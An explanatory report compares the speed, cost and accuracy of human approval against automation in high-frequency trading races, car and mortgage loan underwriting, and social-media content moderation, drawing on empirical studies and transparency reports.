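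Requiring all brokers to check orders can remove much of the disadvantage of doing so. Wedbush, a brokerage that supported checks on all orders, argued that a universal requirement would eliminate the difference in speed and so encourage firms to use the checks. This works only if brokers expect the SEC and other regulators to enforce the rule. Brokers paid about $80 million in fines over the rule's first ten years, according to *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021). That is about $8 million a year, a fourteenth of what the SEC had expected the industry to spend on compliance. A broker that considered only the average fine, and not the risk of a loss like Knight's, could still expect to save money by neglecting its checks.

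## What a delay costs when the fastest firm wins

The SEC was warned that order checks could make some small trading firms unviable. This is plausible for firms that compete in latency races, where the firm whose message reaches the exchange first takes the whole gain.

Suppose a market maker in London offers 1,000 shares of a bank at £5.00. Stock index futures jump in Chicago, and the bank's shares are now worth £5.01. Computers at three trading firms detect the jump and send orders to buy at £5.00, while the market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages about each stock one at a time. If a buy order for all the shares comes first, that buyer gains £10 at the market maker's expense and the other two get nothing. If the cancellation comes first, all three buyers get nothing. A message that arrives too late fails completely, whether it is late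 by a microsecond or an hour.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The usual market data show completed trades and successful cancellations, but not the failed attempts of firms that lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes the error messages sent to firms that were too late. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages on 350 large UK stocks, from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

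An event counted as a race when at least two participants went after the same quote, at least one of them tried to trade on it, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. The allowed gap averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would fall within 500 microseconds of each other only three or four times a day, so few of these races were coincidences. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, the median was 46, and the average was 79. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but got through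 the exchange's systems faster.

On average, races in a FTSE 100 stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but made up about 22% of its trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%.

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the winner's trade price with the market price ten seconds later. The average gain was about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). In 29% of races, the winner was losing money after ten seconds. The totals depend on how close together messages must be, and how many firms must take part, to count as a race.

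| Measure | Main estimate | Range under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume in races | 21% | 10% to 44% |
| Average gain per race | £1.85 | £1.58 to £2.98 |
| Gains as a share of all trading | 0.0042% | 0.0020% to 0.0074% |
| UK total, 2015 | About £60 million | £29 million to £108 million |
| Global total, 2018 | $4.8 billion | $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion |

Aquilina and colleagues describe the gains as a tax on trading, because market makers pass their losses on to other investors. The tax is about £42 per £1 million traded, which a household saving for retirement would hardly notice.

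The global total is much less certain than the London figures. It comes from applying a rate measured over nine weeks on one exchange to share trading around the world, without adjusting for differences between markets. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where races occur too.

### What first place is worth

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much more a firm earns by being faster than its rivals, which the London figures on the size of the prize do not show. It uses confidential records from Sweden's financial regulator that identify the firms behind each trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. Sixteen of those firms are high-frequency trading firms.

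They measured how soon each firm sent an order after someone traded on one of its quotes, and ranked the firms each month by their fastest responses. They then estimated daily revenue and trading volume by rank, holding constant each firm's absolute reaction time, inventory and trading style.

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (kronor) | Trading volume per day (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest firm | 51,000 | 680 million |
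| Second to fifth | 26,300 | 399 million |
| All others | 10,900 | 198 million |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Its 51,000 kronor, worth roughly $6,500 at the end of 2014, came from only 25 stocks in one country. When Baron and colleagues estimated revenue separately for each place, it fell at every step from first to fifth. The estimates are imprecise. The fastest firm's estimated lead over the rest of the top five was about 24,600 kronor, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 49,000.

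These figures are revenues, so they don't subtract what firms spend on speed. But in the public accounts of five high-frequency trading firms, fixed costs such as equipment and data were not a consistently larger share of revenue at the bigger firms. Baron and colleagues therefore treat differences in revenue as a fair guide to differences in profit.

Most of the fastest firm's advantage came from trading more, because its speed let it reach more of the good trades first. Dividing revenue by volume in the table suggests that it also earned slightly more per krona traded. But a direct test found no consistent link between speed and revenue per krona, so being faster did not make firms better at picking trades.

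Rank also mattered more than absolute speed. Slower firms earned less in a model with absolute reaction time alone, but absolute reaction time had no detectable effect once the model included rank. It may still have had some effect, since the two measures are closely related and hard to separate in a sample of 16 firms. The trend over time also suggests that rank mattered more. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, while average revenue per firm showed no clear trend. Firms spent money to get faster, but their rivals' spending canceled out much of the benefit.

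Perhaps the fastest firms were better run and would have earned more anyway. To test this, Baron and colleagues studied two upgrades to colocation, a service in which a trading firm pays to place its computers beside the exchange's. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in March 2011 and September 2012, and not every firm used them. Around these dates, three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell.

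Average daily revenue at the firms that rose went from about 9,500 to 52,800 kronor. At the firms that fell, it went from 31,600 to 32,800 kronor, so they missed out on a large increase but didn't earn less. Their trading volume dropped by about 11%. Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it rests on only seven firms. Firms also chose whether to upgrade, and those that did may have improved their trading software at the same time.

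### Why a person can't approve these orders

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. That is more than 5,000 times the median winning margin in London, and it doesn't include the time to read the order. The London data are more than a decade old, and races have become faster since.

The race is over long before a person can approve an order, whether approval takes one second or ten. A firm that required approval for each order would therefore give up practically all its income from races, however well it trained its staff. On the main estimate, a firm that won a fifth of UK races would lose about £12 million a year, before subtracting what it spends on speed.

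A firm that requires human approval for orders would lose more if it also required approval for cancellations. A late order to buy usually costs a firm only the gain it might have made. More than 90% of attempts to trade in the London races used orders that expire at once if they can't be filled, for which the exchange charged a penny. A late cancellation, however, leaves an outdated price open for rivals to trade on. Aquilina and colleagues found that firms whose quotes rivals took in races lost an average of 0.018% of the value of those trades. On trades outside races, firms that posted quotes earned about 0.002%.

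Even fully automated firms often failed to cancel in time. The six fastest firms tried to cancel in about 35% of races involving their quotes, and other firms tried in about 8%. A market maker that had to wait for a person to decide would lose nearly every such race, and would have to quote worse prices or stop quoting.

People can still set limits beforehand, as they do under the market access rule. They can also make the many investment decisions that don't depend on microseconds. A pension fund manager who spends an hour deciding whether to buy a stock isn't competing on speed, although the software that carries out the purchase may trade with firms that are.

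### When the fastest firms slow down together

In 2011 and 2012 the fastest traders sent information between Chicago and New York over microwave networks, which were about 30% faster than fiber-optic cable. Heavy rain or snow disrupted the microwaves, so these traders temporarily lost their lead over everyone who used the cable. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) used the disruptions as a natural experiment. Traders can't choose the weather, so this is a cleaner test of speed than the colocation upgrades.

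Shkilko and Sokolov found that adverse selection and trading costs fell during the disruptions. A lasting removal of the speed gap had similar effects and also increased the gains from trade. Trading costs could have risen instead, because speed also helps market makers withdraw outdated prices, which may allow them to offer better ones.

Bad weather, like the compulsory order checks of November 2011, slowed the fastest firms together instead of putting one of them behind the others. The evidence doesn't extend to human approval, because bad weather delayed the microwave users by a few thousandths of a second at most and trading stayed fully automated. If every market maker had to wait for a person before changing a price, prices would be out of date for much longer, and trading costs could well rise.

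### When a tiny delay matters

A delay of a few microseconds can cost this much only if the first firm to arrive can take the whole prize. In the London example, one buyer took all the underpriced shares. The firms also have to learn of the opportunity at about the same time and reach the same conclusion about how to act. Otherwise a slower firm with better information or judgment could still win.

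How much a delay matters also depends on the exchange's rules. Races occur only when an exchange handles messages continuously and one at a time. Some economists have proposed that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval and process them together in an auction. Firms whose orders arrived in the same interval would then compete on price, and a lead of 10 microseconds would usually be worthless. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated races would reduce the cost of trading in the UK stocks they studied by about 17%.

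Finally, a small delay changes which firm is fastest only if rivals are close in speed. In 2010 the fastest firm in the Swedish data reacted in about 62 microseconds, while the five fastest averaged more than 1,280. The leader could probably have added a three-microsecond check, the delay some brokers advertised, and stayed first. By 2014 the leader reacted in about 10 microseconds and the others had nearly caught up, so the same check might have put it behind.

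Most business processes lack these conditions. Many lenders can make loans on the same morning, and some applicants will wait for a lower interest rate or stay with a bank they know. A lender that judges risk well can also earn more than one that answers first. A lender's losses from waiting are likely to grow gradually, so it can win back some of the business with a faster underwriter.

Races also occur outside finance. If a concert hall sells its last 200 tickets to whoever asks first, a buyer whose software waits for approval may get none. But if the hall draws lots among everyone who applies within an hour, that buyer has the same chance as anyone else.

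## Automated and manual loan underwriting

Few borrowers need an answer within microseconds, so a lender can have people decide on loan applications and still stay in business. Many lenders do, while some of their direct competitors automate the decision, which lets researchers compare the two approaches.

### An application's path to a decision

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US lenders decide on car loans, about 90% of which go through dealers. The buyer chooses a car, and the dealer sends a credit application to several lenders. Each lender's software scores the applicant and assigns a risk tier. It then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst.

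An application goes to an analyst if its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, for example because the loan is too large for the value of the car. An analyst also reviews it if the data are incomplete or inconsistent, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The analyst can't fully see which factors the software used, and so judges the file independently. The analyst may call the dealer, and can approve the loan on conditions such as a co-signer or a cheaper car.

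Mortgages involve more paperwork. Lenders run most files through systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. These systems either accept a file or mark it for manual review. Some lenders have also automated the document checks, using software that compares an applicant's payslips with recent bank deposits and looks up employment and property records.

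| Step | Who does it at a highly automated lender |
|---|---|
| Pulling credit data and scoring the applicant | Software |
| Deciding clear cases | Software |
| Deciding exceptions | An underwriter or credit analyst |
| Checking income, assets and identity | Software, with staff for missing or conflicting documents |
| Valuing a house, for a mortgage | A local appraiser |

An underwriter must review exceptions before the process can continue, but doesn't review clear cases unless the applicant uses a legal right to request it. A lender's underwriters may therefore read every file or only a few.

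### Ten days faster on a mortgage

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) measures how much time technology-based lenders save. It uses a restricted version of the records that nearly all US mortgage lenders file with the government. This version gives the exact dates of each application and decision, and the data cover applications from January 2010 to June 2016.

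Researchers identified technology-based lenders by starting a mortgage application at each of 135 large lenders. A lender qualified if its website took them to a pre-approval without sending them to a loan officer. They used archived websites to work out when each lender began offering this. Two lenders qualified in 2010 and 18 by 2017.

Fuster and colleagues compared loans in the same neighborhood and month, controlling for the borrower's income, race and gender, the size and type of the loan, and the type of property. Home-purchase loans took 52 days on average, and technology-based lenders were about nine days faster. Refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces an existing mortgage, took 51 days on average, and technology-based lenders were nine to 15 days faster, depending on the controls.

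The researchers estimate that less than a day of online lenders' speed advantage can be explained by their attracting borrowers who send in paperwork promptly. The advantage generally grew when the researchers added controls, and it remained when they left out banks, which face different regulations.

Technology-based lenders also slowed down less when applications rose. A 10% rise in applications nationwide added 0.7 days to their processing time, compared with 1.3 days at other lenders. Applications in the busiest month were almost three times those in the slowest, so the difference could reach several days during a rush to refinance.

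Fuster and colleagues tested whether technology-based lenders were faster because they screened borrowers less carefully. They looked at loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. Loans from technology-based lenders were about 25% less likely to default than those from other lenders, even after controlling for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Interest rates were almost the same.

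These figures compare whole business models, so they don't show how much time human approval adds. The technology-based lenders still employed underwriters, and other lenders also used automated scoring. The technology-based lenders also collected documents online, worked from central offices instead of branches, and gave staff more specialized jobs. Quicken Loans, one of the largest of them, claimed that importing income and asset data electronically saved its clients 12 days. If that marketing claim is even roughly right, faster paperwork alone could account for the whole gap.

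### A lender that split its applications at random

A cleaner test comes from one of the ten largest US auto lenders, which in 2013 began assigning each application at random, with equal odds, to an underwriter or to software that replaced the underwriter entirely. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the results. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans, according to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides. The borrowers had poor credit, and the average interest rate was about 19%.

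The underwriters worked from written guidelines that grouped borrowers into risk tiers, with an interest rate for each tier. The software put the borrower's risk factors into an equation estimated from past loans, so it didn't need tiers.

The software's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the money invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2%. They were also 6.8% less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, which explains some of the extra profit. But higher rates normally go with riskier borrowers, so the lower default rate suggests the software also predicted risk better.

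The software's lead was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues gives the difference in profit, in percentage points, for nine groups of borrowers:

| Credit score | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.39 | 3.98 | 5.31 |
| Medium | 1.77 | 2.92 | 3.52 |
| High | 2.64 | 2.45 | 2.44 |

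The software did better on average in all nine groups, although the study's abstract describes performance on simple, low-risk loans as similar. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity separately from risk. They trained a model on more than 15 years of earlier loans and called a loan complex if the model tended to predict defaults badly for loans of that kind. The software's lead grew with complexity even among loans that were equally likely to default.

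### How pay affected the underwriters

Some of the underwriters' shortfall came from how the lender paid them. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reports that they received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The lender competed with others for each loan, so an underwriter who offered a low interest rate was more likely to win the contract and the payment.

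A lending rule made this problem visible. If a risky borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, many of them to borrowers who had been bankrupt. The software's loans showed no such pattern. Just below the limit, they were about eight percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans, and the software's profit advantage was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 overall.

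A lender could fix part of this by changing the underwriters' pay, without removing them. Indarte also points out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the growing gap on those loans could reflect incentives as well as the limits of human judgment.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate future payments on many of the others. The profit gap was nearly the same, 2.5 points, among the loans whose term had ended. Indarte notes that without data on rejected applicants, it is hard to confirm that the lender assigned applications at random. False holds cannot be identified without that data either.

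The underwriters also made decisions in place of the software rather than reviewing its recommendations, so the 10.2% is the gain from replacing human judgment with an equation. A lender whose underwriters saw the software's recommendation and changed it only occasionally might lose much less.

### Half a day on a car loan

An early draft of the study *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) also compared speed. When software underwrote the loan, the lender paid the dealer about half a day sooner. This shortened the time between the car's sale and the payment by 4.3%, which implies a total of roughly 12 days. The figure is provisional because the draft is marked as preliminary and not for citation, but it comes from random assignment within one company.

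Most of those days went to work other than underwriting. After winning a loan, the lender spent several days verifying the borrower's information, whether software or an underwriter had approved the loan. So removing the underwriter saved far less time than the nine-to-15-day difference between mortgage lenders with different business models.

The half day does not include the time before the sale, when the dealer is collecting offers from lenders. A slow answer could matter more then, because a dealer with a customer at the desk may accept another lender's offer.

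### Labor cost per loan

The $41 commission is about 0.23% of the average loan of about $17,800. The software's 2.7-point lead in profit was worth roughly $480 on a loan of that size. Jansen and colleagues measured profit from borrowers' payments and the money invested in the loan, so the $480 doesn't include any savings on underwriters' pay. If the lender replaced its underwriters and saved the whole commission, more than 90% of its gain would come from better lending decisions.

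The commission probably understates the labor cost because it leaves out the quarterly pay and the time spent on applications that never became loans. dotData's *Automated Loan Decisioning* puts the typical cost of underwriting a car loan at $40 to $70 per application, with each underwriter handling 80 to 120 applications a month. dotData sells software that automates these decisions and gives no source for the cost.

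The auto lender received about 14 applications for each loan it made, so if a person spent $40 to $70 worth of time on each application, every completed loan would cost $570 to $1,000 in underwriting labor. A lender that sends only exceptions to a person would pay much less. dotData also cites research by Origence, another seller of lending technology, in which automating document processing, though not the decision to lend, reduced the staff a lender needed from 6.4 full-time employees to 2.8.

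Labor costs matter most for small loans, because reading a file for a $1,000 loan can take as long as reading one for $20,000. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US businesses emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that automation made smaller loans possible and widened the area banks could serve. Lenders carried no credit risk in this program, so better predictions of default can't explain these effects.

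### Borrowers who don't wait

The auto experiment partly tests whether human review drives applicants away. Half of the applications went to the software and half to underwriters, and each half produced about half of the loans. Removing the underwriter therefore didn't noticeably raise the share of applications that became loans.

But the software's loans carried higher interest, which should have reduced their number. Its faster answers may have offset this, or it may have approved more applicants. The even split is consistent with both explanations, and also with dealers caring very little about speed.

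Mortgage borrowers seem to value a faster process. Fuster and colleagues found that technology-based lenders increased their share of US mortgage lending from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016 and became popular in places where processing had been slow. Where their market share was eight percentage points higher, homeowners were about 10% more likely to refinance. An easier application could have produced the same pattern, even if approval took just as long.

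dotData, a vendor, says that applications sent to manual review often end in rejection or abandonment. This is plausible, but lenders send their doubtful cases to manual review, and many of those would end the same way under any system. A fair comparison would match reviewed applicants with similar ones who skipped the review.

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studies a major automated mortgage system that restricted the evaluation of some applicants because of poor data, then dropped the restrictions. More people got mortgages afterward, with no noticeable increase in credit risk, so the restrictions had evidently held back creditworthy applicants. However, the study measures access to credit after a rule change, not how many applicants give up while waiting for a decision.

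### When human discretion helps

People can also improve on a machine's recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

In November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the companies an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The other half saw only the recommendation. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment. Over the next three months, the gap between actual lending and the recommended limits grew 18% more in the slider group than in the other group. Total lending didn't change. The slider group made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

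Customers of the slider group later paid more promptly, and their credit scores improved. But the improvement came only from private firms that had neither public accounts nor social media profiles. For other customers, extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk, probably because the neural network already had enough information about them.

The results differed where several suppliers competed for the same customer. There, the slider group took on worse credit risks but received larger orders afterward. The neural network predicted only late payment, while the people using the slider may also have considered sales. Judged by defaults alone, those decisions would count as mistakes.

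The experiment compared more discretion with less, because companies without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, some of them only with a manager's approval. Credit2B didn't record how people moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. Three months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello also serves on Credit2B's advisory board. The study doesn't report how much staff time the adjustments took, so their benefit can't be weighed against that time.

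### What would reconcile the results

The auto lender's software replaced human judgment, while Credit2B's users started from the software's answer and changed it when they saw a reason to. Both results could hold at the same company, because software might outperform an underwriter who works alone and still be improved when that underwriter corrects a few of its answers.

The people in the two experiments also had different information. Underwriters at the auto lender mostly saw an application form and a credit report, which the software could also use. A supplier may visit a customer's premises, know its managers and see its orders rise or fall.

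Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found support for this explanation at an online lender to small businesses in China. Loan officers there see an AI recommendation before they decide, and they added more profit beyond it when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a database. A discussion of the paper gives examples from the officers' written comments, including a borrower's business prospects, family support and explanations for a lawsuit. The officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's, which matches the behavior of the auto underwriters near the 125% limit.

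How a lender tells its staff to use the software may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations than when encouraged to accept them. Officers who approve whatever the software recommends catch fewer mistakes for the same pay.

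Economic conditions also affect the comparison. Khoei studied US car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of an automatic decision jumped at certain credit scores, which allowed a comparison of similar borrowers just above and just below those scores who had different chances of facing a human underwriter. Before the pandemic, automated and manually underwritten loans had similar default rates. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

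The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The method also scales up a small difference between borrowers on either side of each cutoff, so the estimate is sensitive to anything else that changed at the cutoff. In a broader comparison, Khoei found that three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods.

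Khoei attributes the gap to models trained on data from normal times. Government aid had temporarily raised credit scores, and human underwriters could allow for that or for likely layoffs in a borrower's industry. The underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans, while the software kept offering more generous terms. The gap narrowed later, probably as lenders retrained their models on new data.

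One lender could test most of these explanations together by randomly assigning applications to software alone, to underwriters alone, or to underwriters who see the software's recommendation. It would also vary whether it pays underwriters for the loans they sign or for the loans that borrowers repay. It could measure false holds by approving a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise reject.

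### Lenders that kept their underwriters

Khoei's data show little sign that lenders were giving up human underwriting. The overall share of automated loans barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while Nissan's lending arm still used people for more than half of its loans and Fifth Third Bank used them for all. If human underwriting were a large competitive disadvantage everywhere, lenders that used it would be giving it up or losing business.

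Some of these lenders may be able to afford a penalty. A carmaker's lending arm exists partly to sell cars, so it can accept a lower profit on loans than an independent lender could. Others may keep underwriters as insurance against a crisis and accept the extra cost in ordinary years.

It is difficult for lenders to add manual underwriting after a crisis has started. During the pandemic, lenders with both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Khoei attributes this to underwriters already being at capacity and to the time it takes to hire and train new ones. Fully automated lenders had no underwriting staff.

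According to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied used only human judgment from 2016 to 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back to make the final decision with the AI's advice.

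## Human review in content moderation

A post on a social network usually appears at once, and most human review happens afterward, whereas an underwriter signs before the lender pays out any money.

### A post's path from upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, describes three kinds of automated check. One limits how fast an account can post, to keep out bots. Another looks for copies of material that Facebook has already found to break its rules. The third uses AI models to look for violations that Facebook hasn't seen before. The software may then leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

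Facebook's reviewers give priority to posts that could do serious harm, are spreading quickly or probably break a rule, rather than taking posts in order of arrival. Reports from users go to the same teams. If a user reports a photo as illegal, a reviewer checks it against Facebook's own rules and then, if it passes, against national law. Reviewers also label each violation with the rule it broke, and Meta trains its software on these labels, so part of what it spends on review labor goes toward later automation.

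Nobody has to approve a photo before it appears on Facebook. Ads are more like loan applications, because Facebook reviews each one when the advertiser places the order, but it relies mainly on software for this too.

A slow review queue does not reduce the platform's output, although a harmful post gathers more viewers while it waits. But once Facebook has removed a post, it stays down while Facebook considers any complaint from its author. A user who challenges the termination of an account has no access to any of Facebook in the meantime. For these users, the complaint is a blocking review. If it fails, they can sometimes appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, and they may also be able to go to a certified dispute settlement body or a court.

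### Moderators and their decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish regular figures on their moderators and decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments in the EU, not counting ads or sales listings. Automated systems made 81% of these removals, and people made the rest, about 4.5 million. Facebook also terminated 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically.

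Meta lists 7,932 reviewers who work in the EU's official languages and cover both Facebook and Instagram. Of these, 5,199 work in Spanish or Portuguese, for which Meta has worldwide teams. About 4,600 others around the world review material that can be judged without language skills, such as nudity.

| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Automated decisions on Facebook content later reversed |
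|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

A low reversal rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. The software is probably no better at Estonian than at German, and a language with three reviewers may just have fewer people looking for mistakes.

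Dividing Facebook's 4.5 million human removals by the 7,932 reviewers gives about 560 each in six months, or four or five per working day, which is far below a moderator's actual workload. The calculation leaves out Instagram, sales listings, complaints and, perhaps the largest omission, every post that a reviewer checked and left up. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that each quarter the company's reviewers clear millions of videos its software had flagged.

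TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators there, according to Social Media Today (2026). People were therefore involved in about 6.1 million removals, or about 13 per moderator per working day. This estimate has the same omissions as the estimate of four or five for Facebook, so the difference doesn't show that TikTok's moderators work faster.

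Even the published totals are unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common EU template. Platforms must also enter each moderation action in a public database, and the two sources should agree. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service but entered only 169 million in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million and entered about 150,000.

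The sources also conflict on human involvement. Pinterest reported that software alone made a very large share of its decisions, but labeled 99% of decisions in its database entries as only partly automated. X marked nearly all its entries as free of automation, even though it supposedly acted on the same day users created the content. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators with no particular language and didn't explain their role. Some platforms may also count a moderator once for each language they speak. A firm would get a better measure of its own output per moderator from its internal records.

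Response times are easier to interpret, at least where a platform says that people did the work. Facebook received about 654,000 user notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025 and reviewed all of them manually except duplicates, to which it applied the original decision. The median time from notice to first action was 9.2 hours. It was 8.4 hours for notices from trusted flaggers, the expert organizations that national authorities approve to report illegal content. TikTok's median for reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025 was 3.05 hours, according to Social Media Today.

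Most of those hours were probably waiting time, since reading a post rarely takes long. Facebook removed or restricted something in response to about 19% of the user notices. Reviewers therefore spent much of their time confirming that posts could stay up, and a count of removals leaves out that work.

### People and AI models on the same videos

Transparency reports don't give the cost of a decision. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, estimated it by comparing professional reviewers with six AI models on the same 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. All four authors work for Zefr, a brand safety company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from videos they consider unsuitable. Reviewing videos for this purpose resembles content moderation, but an unsuitable video doesn't necessarily break any platform's rules.

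The sample had 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which advertisers such as alcohol brands need to avoid. Reviewers and models judged only the first minute of each video. Levi and colleagues scored their judgments with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that were unsuitable) with recall (the share of unsuitable videos that were flagged) and has a maximum of 1.

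| Reviewer | F1 score | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 4 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 2 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.90 | $28 | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

Human review costs about 35 times as much as Flash-Lite. The reported precision and recall imply that people made roughly 40 mistakes and Flash-Lite nearly 160, so the advertiser would pay about $8 for each mistake that human review avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistake is. An alcohol brand may face legal trouble if its ad runs before a cartoon, but it loses very little if it misses a suitable cooking video.

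Some of the models' mistakes came from taking words out of context. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company.

The comparison favors people on accuracy because Zefr's own reviewers supplied the answers treated as correct, and a senior colleague checked a sample. It also understates the cost of human review, because Levi and colleagues multiplied review time by an hourly rate, which leaves out training, management and the idle time needed to keep a queue short. For the models, they counted the cost of computing but not of the engineers who set up the system. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the accuracy gap has probably narrowed.

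Levi and colleagues suggest letting AI screen videos before people see them. If Gemini 2.0 Flash screened the videos and people checked only those it flagged, people would review about 960 of the 1,500, and the total cost would fall by 30%, to about $680. The saving is modest because more than half of the sample was unsuitable. On a platform where one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a filter could spare people nearly all of the work.

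### When YouTube's reviewers went home

When the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers in 2020, it let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that this would take down some acceptable ones. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

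The table takes removals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals from the polling company YouGov, and reinstatement rates from YouTube. The number of appeals for the first quarter follows from YouTube's statement that appeals doubled.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
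| Appeals | About 160,000 | About 320,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | About 160,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

In a quarter when YouTube relied more on automation, removals doubled, but successful appeals quadrupled. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube put extra resources into appeals, so some of the labor moved there. To limit the harm to creators, YouTube also stopped giving most of them a strike, a formal penalty, when no person had reviewed the removal.

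The 1.4% figure is a minimum estimate of wrongful removals, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and many owners of wrongly removed videos may not have appealed. But people who appeal are more likely to have a good case than those who don't, so probably fewer than half of all removals were wrong. The true share could be anywhere between 1.4% and 50%.

YouTube lowered its standard for removal at the same time as it lost reviewers, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of human review. With the old standard, software might have made fewer wrongful removals and missed more harmful videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also notes that in June 2020 the company corrected the appeals total to count only appeals against video removals.

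YouGov reports that YouTube later brought back human moderators after the software had removed too much content. The company assigned them to the areas where it expected them to have the greatest impact.

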